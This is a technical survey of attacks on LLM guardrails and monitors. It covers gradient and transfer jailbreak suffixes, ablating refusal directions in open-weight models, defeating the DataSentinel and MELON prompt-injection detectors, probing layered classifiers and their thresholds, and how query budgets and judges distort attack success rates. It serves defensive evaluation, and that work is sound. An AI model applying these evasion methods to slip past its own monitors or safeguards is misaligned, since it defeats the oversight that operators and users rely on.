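The testers had the same access in all three rows. If they had stopped after the first row, they could have reported a white-box success rate of about 6%. Lowering one score was enough because the monitor needs both scores to be high.

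The paper's main figure for the combined attack is a 53.4% success rate, measured as a share of the suffixes produced. The attack that targets only the toxicity score reached 50% by the same measure, but the two did equally well per request. Success against the fuller version of JBShield reached 30.7%.

Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement, RTV, which checks the internal states at several layers. Their best attack on it, with full knowledge of the defense, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. This is a more serious test than most defenses get from their designers, but the 7% still deserves some of the caution that JBShield's 0% deserved, because Derya and Sunar built both RTV and the attack.

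### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, an attacker who can't see the target model's weights uses the gradients of a similar model instead. "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", which introduced GCG, showed early on that suffixes optimized on open models can work on closed ones.

Attacks prepared on an open model vary a lot in how well they work on closed ones. *TAO-Attack* (2026) prepared a single suffix on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and tested it on closed models. The suffix succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. Vicuna was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why the suffix worked so well on GPT-3.5. All of these targets are old, so the results are weak evidence about the closed models of late 2026.

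Ball and Hasrati (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for what predicts success. Their analysis uses the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal states that distinguishes requests it refuses from requests it answers. Three properties correlated strongly with transfer:

- how strongly the request activates this direction without a suffix
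- how strongly the suffix pushes the internal states away from it
- how far the suffix shifts the internal states in other directions

Similarity in meaning between prompts mattered little. Ball and Hasrati also used these findings to raise the success rate, so transfer does not depend only on chance.

Small changes to a model can stop a prepared suffix from working. *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes prepared on a base model mostly stopped working once the model was adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This could matter for many companies. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners, and 48.1% said they fine-tune models that they got from someone else.

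A suffix that nobody revises after it fails is a static attack, so the *Snare* result shows only that an attacker can't simply copy a string from one model to the other. An attacker who can query the adapted model and revise the string in response might still succeed. Attacks that use pictures still transfer, even to recent products, as Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues showed with deployed chatbots.

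Weights are also a poor secret by the standards of Carlini and colleagues, who accept that a defender may keep some information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and if queries reveal nothing about it. Replacing leaked weights means training a new model, and the attackers in *Beware the Black-Box* used queries to train a working imitation, which is often all an attacker needs. Withholding the weights still makes attacks slower and less reliable, and it prevents the attacker from changing the model.

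### Open-weight models

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone running the model can leave out a separate filter. If the guardrail is part of the weights, they can retrain the model on examples of compliance or edit it directly. Derya and Sunar cite work by Arditi and colleagues, who removed a single direction from the internal states of each of 13 open-weight chat models. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, so an attacker would no longer need a jailbreak, and they kept their general abilities.

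Most white-box tests leave out attackers who can change the model's weights. The JBShield attacker couldn't, and neither could the white-box attacker in the survey by Xu and colleagues. Such tests are relevant to a company that hosts a public model behind its own guardrail, where outsiders can study the weights but can't alter the hosted copy.

The usual rules for threat models don't suit open-weight models, because they exclude attackers who change the weights, which users of these models routinely do. A defender can still make a useful claim about how hard the guardrail is to remove, e.g. that removing it takes at least a certain number of training examples and a certain amount of computing. Researchers could test this claim, whereas "robust to white-box attacks" leaves it unclear whether retraining counts.

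Open-weight models also limit what guardrails on closed models can achieve. If an open-weight model answers a forbidden question just as well, an attacker has little reason to jailbreak a closed one, so a closed model's guardrail matters most for questions that only that model can answer.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta and the security company Norton, argue that research on attacks has drifted away from what attackers do. Real attackers weigh costs against benefits and usually find an easier method than optimization. The paper quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that building a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious traces is much harder than computing an adversarial example.

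Apruzzese and colleagues take their main evidence from a commercial detector of phishing pages. In July 2022 the detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. They went through about half of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had blurred or cropped logos, changed the style of company names, or left the names out, none of which requires a gradient.

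They admit that they can't prove that no attacker used gradients. They also looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain, so their sample would have missed any attack good enough to make the detector confident that the page was harmless.

A competition they describe supports the broader claim that attackers don't need gradients. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors that returned only scores. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two people who knew a lot about web pages, used 320 queries over 42 days.

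Grosse and colleagues used a survey to find out what access attackers could get. Only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders could both access the model and send it inputs, as a white-box attacker needs to do, while 34.6% reported the access needed for black-box attacks. Query limits tended to be either very strict or absent, with 36.5% of respondents allowing no queries, 15.5% allowing fewer than 100 and about the same share setting no limit. Most of the black-box attacks they compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents allowed.

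Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, though every type of attack they studied was possible against some respondents' systems. Their survey is less informative about chatbots because it took place in mid-2023 and left out people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. A public chatbot answers queries from strangers, so it belongs to the minority of systems that are fully open to black-box attackers.

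Carlini and colleagues defend assuming a fully informed attacker partly by appealing to Kerckhoffs' principle. They also argue that weaker tests miss rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate attacker will search for exactly that input. They think every evaluation, whatever its purpose, needs to consider the worst case and should assume an attacker willing to keep trying for as long as it takes.

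The two sides are closer than the title "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues think research can appropriately assume attackers with perfect knowledge, and ask mainly that papers also consider costs and weaker attackers. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask papers that justify a defense by security to describe a realistic adversary. They still disagree about weaker attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues see high practical value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, while Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who don't know that a defense exists.

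Recent papers have continued the argument, mostly outside LLMs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't get gradients from network intrusion detection systems or query them freely, so resource-intensive defenses against gradient attacks bring little benefit. The 2025 malware paper answers the general objection by saying that an attacker could replace the gradient with random guesses and otherwise proceed in the same way. This reply seems right where attackers can make many attempts, but much weaker where they can't.

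The objection that real attackers lack the weights is reasonable against embedding-space attacks on closed models. Guardrail designers can't use it to dismiss the attacks that broke defenses in 2025, because most of those attacks worked through text.

Whether protection is worth its price is a separate question. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, advise most companies against paying for robust models. In their model, an ordinary system has accuracy $A$, a robust one has accuracy $A-z$, and a share $p$ of inputs are attacks. Attacks always fool the ordinary system, but fool the robust one only as often as it makes ordinary errors. If an ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$, and training is free, the robust system is worthwhile when

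$$p\,c_a\,(A-z)\;>\;(1-p)\,c_n\,z$$

With equal costs, this simplifies to $pA>z$. For a system with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, robustness may lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues add that the answer can change when a successful attack costs far more than an ordinary error.

That is often the situation with guardrails. Suppose $A$ is 95%, one message in a million is a serious attack, and the guardrail stops 94% of attacks but causes errors on an additional 1% of harmless messages. The guardrail is then worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 10,600 times as much damage as an ordinary error, which is quite plausible for help with a weapon but not for a rude joke. If the guardrail stopped only 10% of attacks, as two of the filters did against the 2025 search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the threshold would be about 100,000.

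## What the attacker knows about the monitor

An attacker's chance of success depends on what they know about the monitor as well as on their access to the model. In 2017, researchers measured how much this knowledge helps in attacks on image classifiers, and there is now some evidence for language models too.

### Three attackers and ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, which are monitors that flag altered images. They defined three attackers:

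- The unaware attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks the bare classifier.
- The design-only attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its makers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
- The fully informed attacker has the parameters as well.

An attacker who knows more about the detector can still do everything that a less informed attacker can. Testing against an attacker who knows only the detector's design is therefore informative only when the detector stops the unaware attacker but not the fully informed one.

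A detector that Kathrin Grosse and others proposed in 2017 is such a case. Its makers first attack an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits. They then add the altered images to the training data under a new eleventh label, "adversarial", and train the network again. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it and ran all three attacks:

| Attacker | Result | Average change to the image | Same attack without the detector |
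|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Detector catches 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Design only | 98% succeed | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Fully informed | 100% succeed | 2.26 | 2.05 |

The detector missed 1.5% of the unaware attacker's images, and the network labeled half of those correctly, so fewer than 1% of the images worked. The fully informed attacker attacked the retrained network and had to change each image only about 10% more, measured by $\ell_2$ distance, than without the detector.

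The design-only attacker trained a substitute detector. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a detector on each half, attacked the first and tested the resulting images on the second. This attack needed more than twice as much distortion as the fully informed one, but nearly all of the increase came from having to transfer the attack between models. The same attacker needed almost as much distortion against a network with no detector, so keeping the detector's parameters secret barely made the attack harder.

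Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed even against the unaware attacker, mainly because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. Against the fully informed attacker, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Carlini and Wagner considered only one detector "not completely broken". It runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the answers vary. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of the images from an attacker unaware of it. It still caught 60% of the images from their first fully informed attack. After they changed the attack's objective, 98% of the images evaded the detector. The changes to the CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

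Other researchers later cited this paper to justify testing only against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues explain that the paper included this attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it. They say its authors regret not making this explicit, and they ask others to stop citing the paper to justify such limited tests.

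### Data Sentinel's secret key

Some LLM defenses depend on a secret by design. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) prompts a separate detection model to repeat a secret key, a random string of seven characters, and ignore the untrusted data that follows. If the model's output doesn't contain the key, the model has probably obeyed an instruction hidden in the data.

An ordinary model sometimes ignores a hidden instruction and repeats the key, which lets the injection through. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to be more vulnerable to injections. The training alternates between two steps, much like adversarial training for images. First, a simulated attacker uses GCG to search for injections that evade detection and still redirect the application's main model. Then the detection model learns not to repeat the key when it reads those injections.

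Data Sentinel assumes an attacker with unusually broad knowledge, who has the weights of both models and knows the wording of the detection instruction. Only the key is secret, and the paper compares it to a key in cryptography. In the paper's tests, the detector missed at most 7% of injections from existing attacks and almost never flagged clean data. The paper also reports that the detector withstood three adaptive attacks, as long as the injected task differed from the user's task.

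*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can evade detection without knowing the secret key that the detection model is told to return. The model reads the key and the hostile text in the same prompt, so the hostile text can get the model to return the key. This worked for 94% of 500 random keys. The attacker wrote the attack by hand, knowing the wording of the detection instruction but only able to send queries.

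Their analysis explains why Data Sentinel's training made this worse. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the probability that the detection model follows its own instruction despite an injection, and $\epsilon_2$ the probability that it follows the injection. Normally only the first leads to a miss. If following the injection also produces the key, then

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$$

A model usually follows one instruction or the other, so this sum is close to 1. Training the model to follow injections reduces $\epsilon_1$ but raises $\epsilon_2$. In the experiments, the detection rate was 53.5% when the injected task was text summarization, but below 13% for the other six types of task and as low as about 1.5%. On some models and tasks, up to 88% of injections both evaded detection and achieved their goal.

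This attack stayed within the stated threat model, since the attacker neither knew nor guessed the key. Liu and colleagues trained the detection model on attacks found by a simulated attacker that had the key, but this didn't prepare the model for a short handwritten attack.

In their 2025 retest, Nasr and colleagues got past Data Sentinel with a reinforcement learning attacker that redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it, for example by presenting sentiment analysis as a kind of spam detection. The attack bypassed the defense in every case, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. Liu and colleagues had already conceded a similar weakness, that Data Sentinel is less effective when the attacker's task matches the user's.

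### MELON's hidden second run

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request. It runs the agent twice on the same retrieved data, once with the user's request and once with a neutral prompt, such as one asking for a summary of the data. If both runs make similar tool calls, such as sending an email to the same stranger, the calls probably came from the data, and MELON stops the agent.

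MELON also saves all earlier tool calls from the second run, because an agent without a user task often follows the injected instructions sooner.

The MELON paper uses the usual threat model for prompt injection and doesn't state whether the attacker knows about the defense. On AgentDojo, MELON reduced the success rate of four standard types of injection from 28.5% to 1.27% against an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defense implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing its neutral prompt. An attacker who knew the prompt could write an injection that behaves differently in MELON's two runs.

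Nasr and colleagues tested both assumptions with their search attack on the same model:

| Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed injections (Zhu and colleagues) | 1.27% |
| Search, with no knowledge of MELON | 76% |
| Search, with the paper and implementation | 95% |

Without a defense, the same search always succeeded against this model. MELON stopped 24% of attacks while it was secret and 5% once it was known, so secrecy accounted for about four-fifths of its remaining protection against the search. But MELON lost most of its protection before the attacker learned anything about it. Repeated attempts with feedback raised the success rate from around 1% for fixed injections to 76%, though this comparison is rough because the fixed injections came from a larger set of scenarios.

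Many attacks also don't need the secret. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 injections that evaded MELON in their tests. Of these, 73% worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON checks only tool calls, so it missed these attacks.

Zhu and colleagues also propose using many neutral prompts and averaging the results. If $\mu$ is the average similarity between the two runs during an attack, $\theta$ the threshold for raising an alarm and $n$ the number of prompts, they bound the chance of missing the attack by

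$$e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}$$

With 100 prompts, $\mu = 0.7$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the formula gives about 0.03%. It applies only if $\mu$ is above $\theta$, and an informed attacker tries to push $\mu$ below $\theta$. The formula also treats the second runs as independent, although they all use the same model and the same hostile data.

### Which secrets are legitimate

Carlini and colleagues consider a secret legitimate only if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Model weights don't meet these conditions.

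Randomness that the defense draws anew for each input meets both conditions, as long as the attacker is allowed to know its distribution. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output doesn't, because the attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

The same two conditions can be applied to secrets that guardrails might rely on:

| Secret | Easy to replace? | Safe from extraction? |
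|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Yes | Yes, if the cipher is sound |
| Data Sentinel's key | Yes | No |
| Hidden prompt | Yes | Often not |
| Classifier's threshold | Partly | No |
| Classifier's training data | No | Partly, but attackers can often do without it |

An encryption key is a random number, so replacing it doesn't weaken the cipher, and a sound cipher reveals nothing useful about the key even to someone who can have messages of their choice encrypted. Data Sentinel's key is just as easy to replace, but it is placed where an attacker can use it through hostile text, a difference that the comparison with cryptography leaves out.

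A hidden prompt is easy to edit. Zhu and colleagues tried four alternatives to MELON's neutral prompt and the success rate of fixed attacks barely changed, so an operator could switch prompts often. The bigger problem is extraction through a prompt leak attack, in which the attacker manipulates a model into revealing its instructions. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) used such attacks on a document chatbot to compare three open-source injection detectors. Extracting a prompt is harder from a monitor that returns only a verdict than from a chatbot that writes paragraphs. Switching prompts helps only if the attacker needs the exact wording, and an attacker who knows how MELON works may need only a rough idea of it.

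The defender can't choose the threshold freely, because one that is too strict blocks too many harmless requests and one that is too lenient misses attacks. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can estimate the threshold by computing scores privately and comparing them with the service's verdicts. Each well-chosen query halves the range in which the threshold could lie, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. An attacker without a copy can't do this, but they can get a message through without knowing the threshold.

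Training data is slow and expensive to replace, since the defender has to collect new examples and retrain. It may be fairly hard to extract, but the 2017 experiments suggest that attackers often don't need it. The attacker who knew only the design of Grosse's detector beat it using different training images of the same kind. For another of the ten detectors, which compares each new image with stored training images, Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the data and the attacker the other 5%, and the attack worked with no additional distortion. These datasets were public, though, so the attacker's images closely resembled the defender's. A company with unusual private data might be better protected.

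### What a refusal reveals about layers

Companies often place several monitors around a model, so an attacker has to get past all of them. The difficulty depends partly on whether the attacker can tell from a refusal which monitor blocked the request.

Suppose two layers each let through one in 100 variations of a request, and the attacker can find a way past each layer separately and then combine the two. An attacker who sees which layer blocked each attempt needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 200 in total. If every refusal looks the same, the attacker has to get past both layers at once by chance, which takes about 10,000 attempts.

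McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *STACK* on a pipeline they built from open models. One classifier reads the request, a language model answers, and a second classifier reads the answer. They set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which favors the defender because it is stricter than most products could be. The best existing attack they tried, which rephrases requests persuasively, never succeeded on a set of clearly harmful requests.

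They then developed an attack that works on one layer at a time. When the attacker had text-only access and knew which layer had blocked each query, the best of four versions succeeded on 71% of the same requests. The success rate was 33% when they instead prepared the attack on a different pipeline of their own and transferred it.

The gap between 71% and 33% only roughly measures how much hiding which layer blocked a request protects the system, because the two attacks also differed in other ways. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues selected the transferred attacks by testing them on the target's individual classifiers. A real attacker who couldn't tell the layers apart would have had to test them against the whole pipeline.

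In 2025, attackers could find out which component of some deployed systems had blocked a query. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the interface for Claude Opus 4 disclosed it, and for GPT-5 an attacker could infer it by comparing successive queries. Both models are now old, and their makers may have changed this.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request. They also suggest sending every request through all the layers, even if the first one flags it, because a faster refusal would show that an early layer was responsible. This wastes some computation on requests the system has already decided to refuse.

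### Whether layers fail together

Adding a second layer helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of attacks that get past each layer, and $\rho$ the correlation between their failures. If both layers see the same input and neither changes what the other sees, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 5.5% if their failures had a correlation of 0.5.

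*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) tested seven layers of defense around Vicuna-7B against an attacker who knew which defense they faced and optimized against it. The layers included a filter for improbable text, two probes (simple classifiers that read the model's internal states), a system prompt encouraging refusal, and a guard model, which is a language model trained to recognize harmful requests and answers. The attacker had 100 harmful requests and used an automated search that recombined fluent framing sentences.

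The study first attacked each layer separately and checked whether the same requests got past different layers. Among the 15 pairs of layers that exclude the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Running the same attack twice on the model with no defense gave a similar correlation of 0.62, so most of the apparent overlap exists because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The study found no evidence that any pair of layers shares a weakness beyond that, but it did not show that the layers fail independently.

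They then attacked the combined system:

| Defense | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best single layer, without the guard model | 65% |
| Six layers without the guard model, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| Same six layers, attacked together | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven layers | 2% |

The prediction was too optimistic in assuming that a request would get past the six layers together only if it had gotten past each of them separately. The combined system also refused more harmless requests than the separate results implied. The model alone refused 8% of them, and 60% had been refused by at least one layer on its own, but the seven-layer system refused 83%. These requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the rate for ordinary traffic would presumably be lower.

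Almost all the protection came from the guard model, and the amount of protection depended on the kind of attack. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote the request after seeing the reply, got past the guard model 19% of the time, though it tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates as the first. A company that ran only the first attack would have thought its guard model was six times as effective as it was against the second.

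The study also allows a direct comparison between informed and unaware attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed took the finished prompts from each search and ran them against all the other layers. Prompts from the search on the undefended model represent an attacker who didn't know that a layer existed:

| Layer | Attack designed for the undefended model | Attack designed for this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 76% | 68% |
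| Probe in the middle of the model | 75% | 73% |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | 68% | 79% |
| Vote over randomly altered prompts | 54% | 60% |
| Guard model | 1% | 3% |

Each figure comes from a single run of 100 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Knowing about the layer seems to have helped the attacker somewhat against the system prompt and perhaps the vote, but hardly at all against the rest. These results don't show that testing against an unskilled, unaware attacker is enough, because the probe blocked 89% of the same harmful requests when they were undisguised.

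The study used two small, old models and only single-turn attacks. On the second model, Llama-2-7B, the seven-layer system stopped all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless request in the test. The method also can't show much about strong layers, because the correlation between failures is hard to estimate when one layer almost never fails. Layers that each stop most attacks might complement each other better than these did.

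Nasr and colleagues also report that their attacks got past several detectors used together, but they still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

### Whether deployed monitors should be secret

The case for secrecy is that it makes attacks harder and requires little of the defender. MELON stopped more attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. McKenzie and colleagues advise companies not to release their monitors, or closely related models, as open models or through a separate moderation service, because attackers could use these to prepare transfer attacks. They also suggest training monitors on private data, or starting from a model that isn't public, so that an attacker's substitute model resembles the real monitor less.

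Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle even to attackers with only black-box access. The principle holds that a system should stay secure when attackers know how it works. Each verdict also reveals a little about how a monitor behaves. If a monitor's protection depends on secrecy, a leak can weaken it for all users at once, with no quick replacement.

Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from finding and reporting flaws. They published the problem with Data Sentinel's key about three months after the design appeared. If a company had kept the same design secret, any attacker who guessed how the monitor worked could still have exploited the flaw. Withholding code does little to stop attackers either. Code for seven of the ten detectors from 2017 was unavailable even on request, but Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those detectors from the papers and broke them.

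I think these arguments are mostly compatible, because they apply to different decisions.

A company can hide its monitor from the public and still test it against people who know exactly how it works. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defense in the system. If the company also runs the test without sharing those details, the difference between the two attack success rates estimates how much protection it would lose if they leaked. For MELON, the difference was 19 percentage points.

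## Query budgets, flagged attempts and account bans

An attack success rate is ambiguous unless the query budget is stated. How much extra attempts help an attacker depends mostly on how hard the individual requests are and on the consequences of each failed attempt.

### The repeated-attempts formula

The earlier example of 1,000 attempts with a 1% chance each is a case of a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before, then $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

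$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a guardrail that stops 99.9% of attempts, $p = 0.001$, which gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A paper could report any of these four figures as the attack success rate for the same guardrail. For small $p$, the result depends almost entirely on the product $np$, so if a guardrail lets through a tenth as many attempts, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

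The formula applies only if the attempts really differ, which according to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) requires randomness in the attack or its target. The paper recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1. The check catches exact repetition, but presumably not the same refusal worded in 1,000 ways.

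### Requests differ in difficulty

In practice, $p$ varies between requests. A model may answer one forbidden question about once in 10 attempts and another about once in 10,000. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using three attacks, 159 harmful requests and two fairly old models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini.

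They assume that $p$ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once is then about

$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that hold out shrinks as a power of $N$, which is much slower than the exponential decline in the simple formula. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a $p$ close to zero, so the decline is slower still.

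With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, for example, the average chance of success per attempt is 9%. Because the chance varies between requests, the attacker succeeds on about 74% of them after 100 attempts each and 89% after 1,000. If every request had a 9% chance, 100 attempts would be enough for nearly all of them.

This makes small tests misleading. An evaluator might make 100 attempts per request, estimate each $p$ from the results and use the simple formula to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues found that these predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average and almost always too low. This is because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimate of $p = 0$, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. But a request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and less than a 1% chance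 of failing 1,000 times in a row. Fitting the Beta distribution to the same data reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

The ranking of attacks can also depend on the query budget. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitalization did worse on a single attempt than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. The random attack had overtaken the trained model by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

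The random-alteration attack comes from a 2024 paper, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes and others. According to Feng and colleagues, it showed that success rates rose sharply with the number of attempts and roughly followed

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) \approx a\,N^{-b}$$

The value of $b$ varied a lot between combinations of attack, model and judge, and nobody could predict it. The newer law gives the same curve when the success rate is close to 1, with $b = \alpha$, so how fast the success rate rises depends on how many very hard requests there are.

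*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested more recent models with TAP, an automated attack that refines its prompts step by step. The first step produced 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1, and by the third step there were few new ones. The study concludes that extra computing brings diminishing returns. We'd expect this pattern whenever easy and hard requests are mixed, because attacks succeed on the easy ones first. It is weak evidence about what would happen to the remaining requests under thousands of attempts, or under an attack that uses its attempts better.

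### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the measurements must be valid. Both conditions often fail in published work.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example compares GCG, the gradient attack on text, with Generation Exploitation, which sends the request unchanged but varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The Generation Exploitation paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG on a Llama 2 model. But it drew 392 responses per request for its own method and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single response. With 392 responses, even a request with a 1% chance of success per response succeeds 98% of the time. Chouldechova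 and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 responses too, using the suffixes it produces along the way.

They then repeated the experiment with 49 responses at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at almost all of them, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered $p$, the chance that a single response succeeds, for many requests, but raised it from practically zero to a small positive value for others.

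Two sets of requests with the same average success rate per attempt can give very different results when the attacker retries. Suppose there are two requests, and $p$ is the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds. If one has $p = 0.4$ and the other has $p = 0$, the average is 20%, and the attacker can never succeed on more than half of the requests. If both have $p = 0.2$, the average is also 20%, but an attacker who makes 49 attempts at each will almost certainly succeed on both.

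Repetition alone is a strong attack, and Chouldechova and colleagues want evidence that new jailbreaks beat it. When they sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with highly random sampling, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, and under 60% for most of the others.

The 83% figure deserves some skepticism, partly for reasons the same paper gives. Many of the 160 "harmful" requests are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The judge also differed from the one in the earlier study.

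Judges matter more as the budget grows. If the true success rate is $s$, and a judge correctly recognizes a share $t$ of real successes but also wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failures, then the expected measured rate for single attempts is

$$t\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

Two models that fail equally often can get different scores from a judge that is equally accurate on both. If each model fails half the time, and the judge flags 90% of the first model's failures ($t = 0.9$) and 30% of its safe answers ($f = 0.3$), the measured failure rate is 60%. With $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the second model's answers, the measured rate is 46%, so the second model looks clearly safer even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

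False positives accumulate over repeated attempts by the same formula as real successes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successes, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, even if the model never complies.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified harmful requests 100 times each to Llama 2 7B, at a commonly used default setting. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes. The count fell to 25 when the judge was a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

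Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing the number of attempts. When an attack that rewrites the request could draw up to 25 responses and one that uses a fictional story got only one, the rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points. When both could draw five, it trailed by 50 points. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one.

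### Equal budgets in CASCADE

With these problems in mind, Luo and Han gave every attack in a group the same query budget in their CASCADE study, so attacks with more variants repeated each one fewer times. In the group with 80 queries per attack, each variant ran twice if the attack had 40 variants and four times if it had 20. The table compares the best attack in each group with the plain requests used as a baseline.

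| Group | Queries per request | Best attack | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about the style of the answer | 5 | 49.5% | 22.7% |
| Invented personas | 5 | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| Suffixes prepared on other models | 15 | 59.2% | 30.0% |
| Disguised requests | 36 | 92.5% | 34.3% |
| Prompts written by a language model | 80 | 76.2% | 36.8% |

These are averages over six undefended models. Some attacks look much weaker when compared with the baseline of plain requests. On Claude Sonnet 4, plain requests succeeded 5% of the time with five queries and 9% with 80. Two of the four attacks in the 80-query group did worse, at 3% and 1%. With 100 requests, gaps of this size could partly be luck, but there is no sign that either attack helped on this model.

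The budget counts only queries to the target. It leaves out the computation used to prepare suffixes on other models and the calls to the language models that write and judge prompts. Whether this is a flaw depends on which of the attacker's resources are scarce.

### The dispute over limits on the attacker

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues wrote that artificially limiting an attacker's computing power, for example to fewer than several thousand steps, is "not meaningful". They argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is clearly right for the attackers they studied, who had the model's weights and ran every step on their own computers. Nobody saw their failed attempts, and they could try again as often as they liked.

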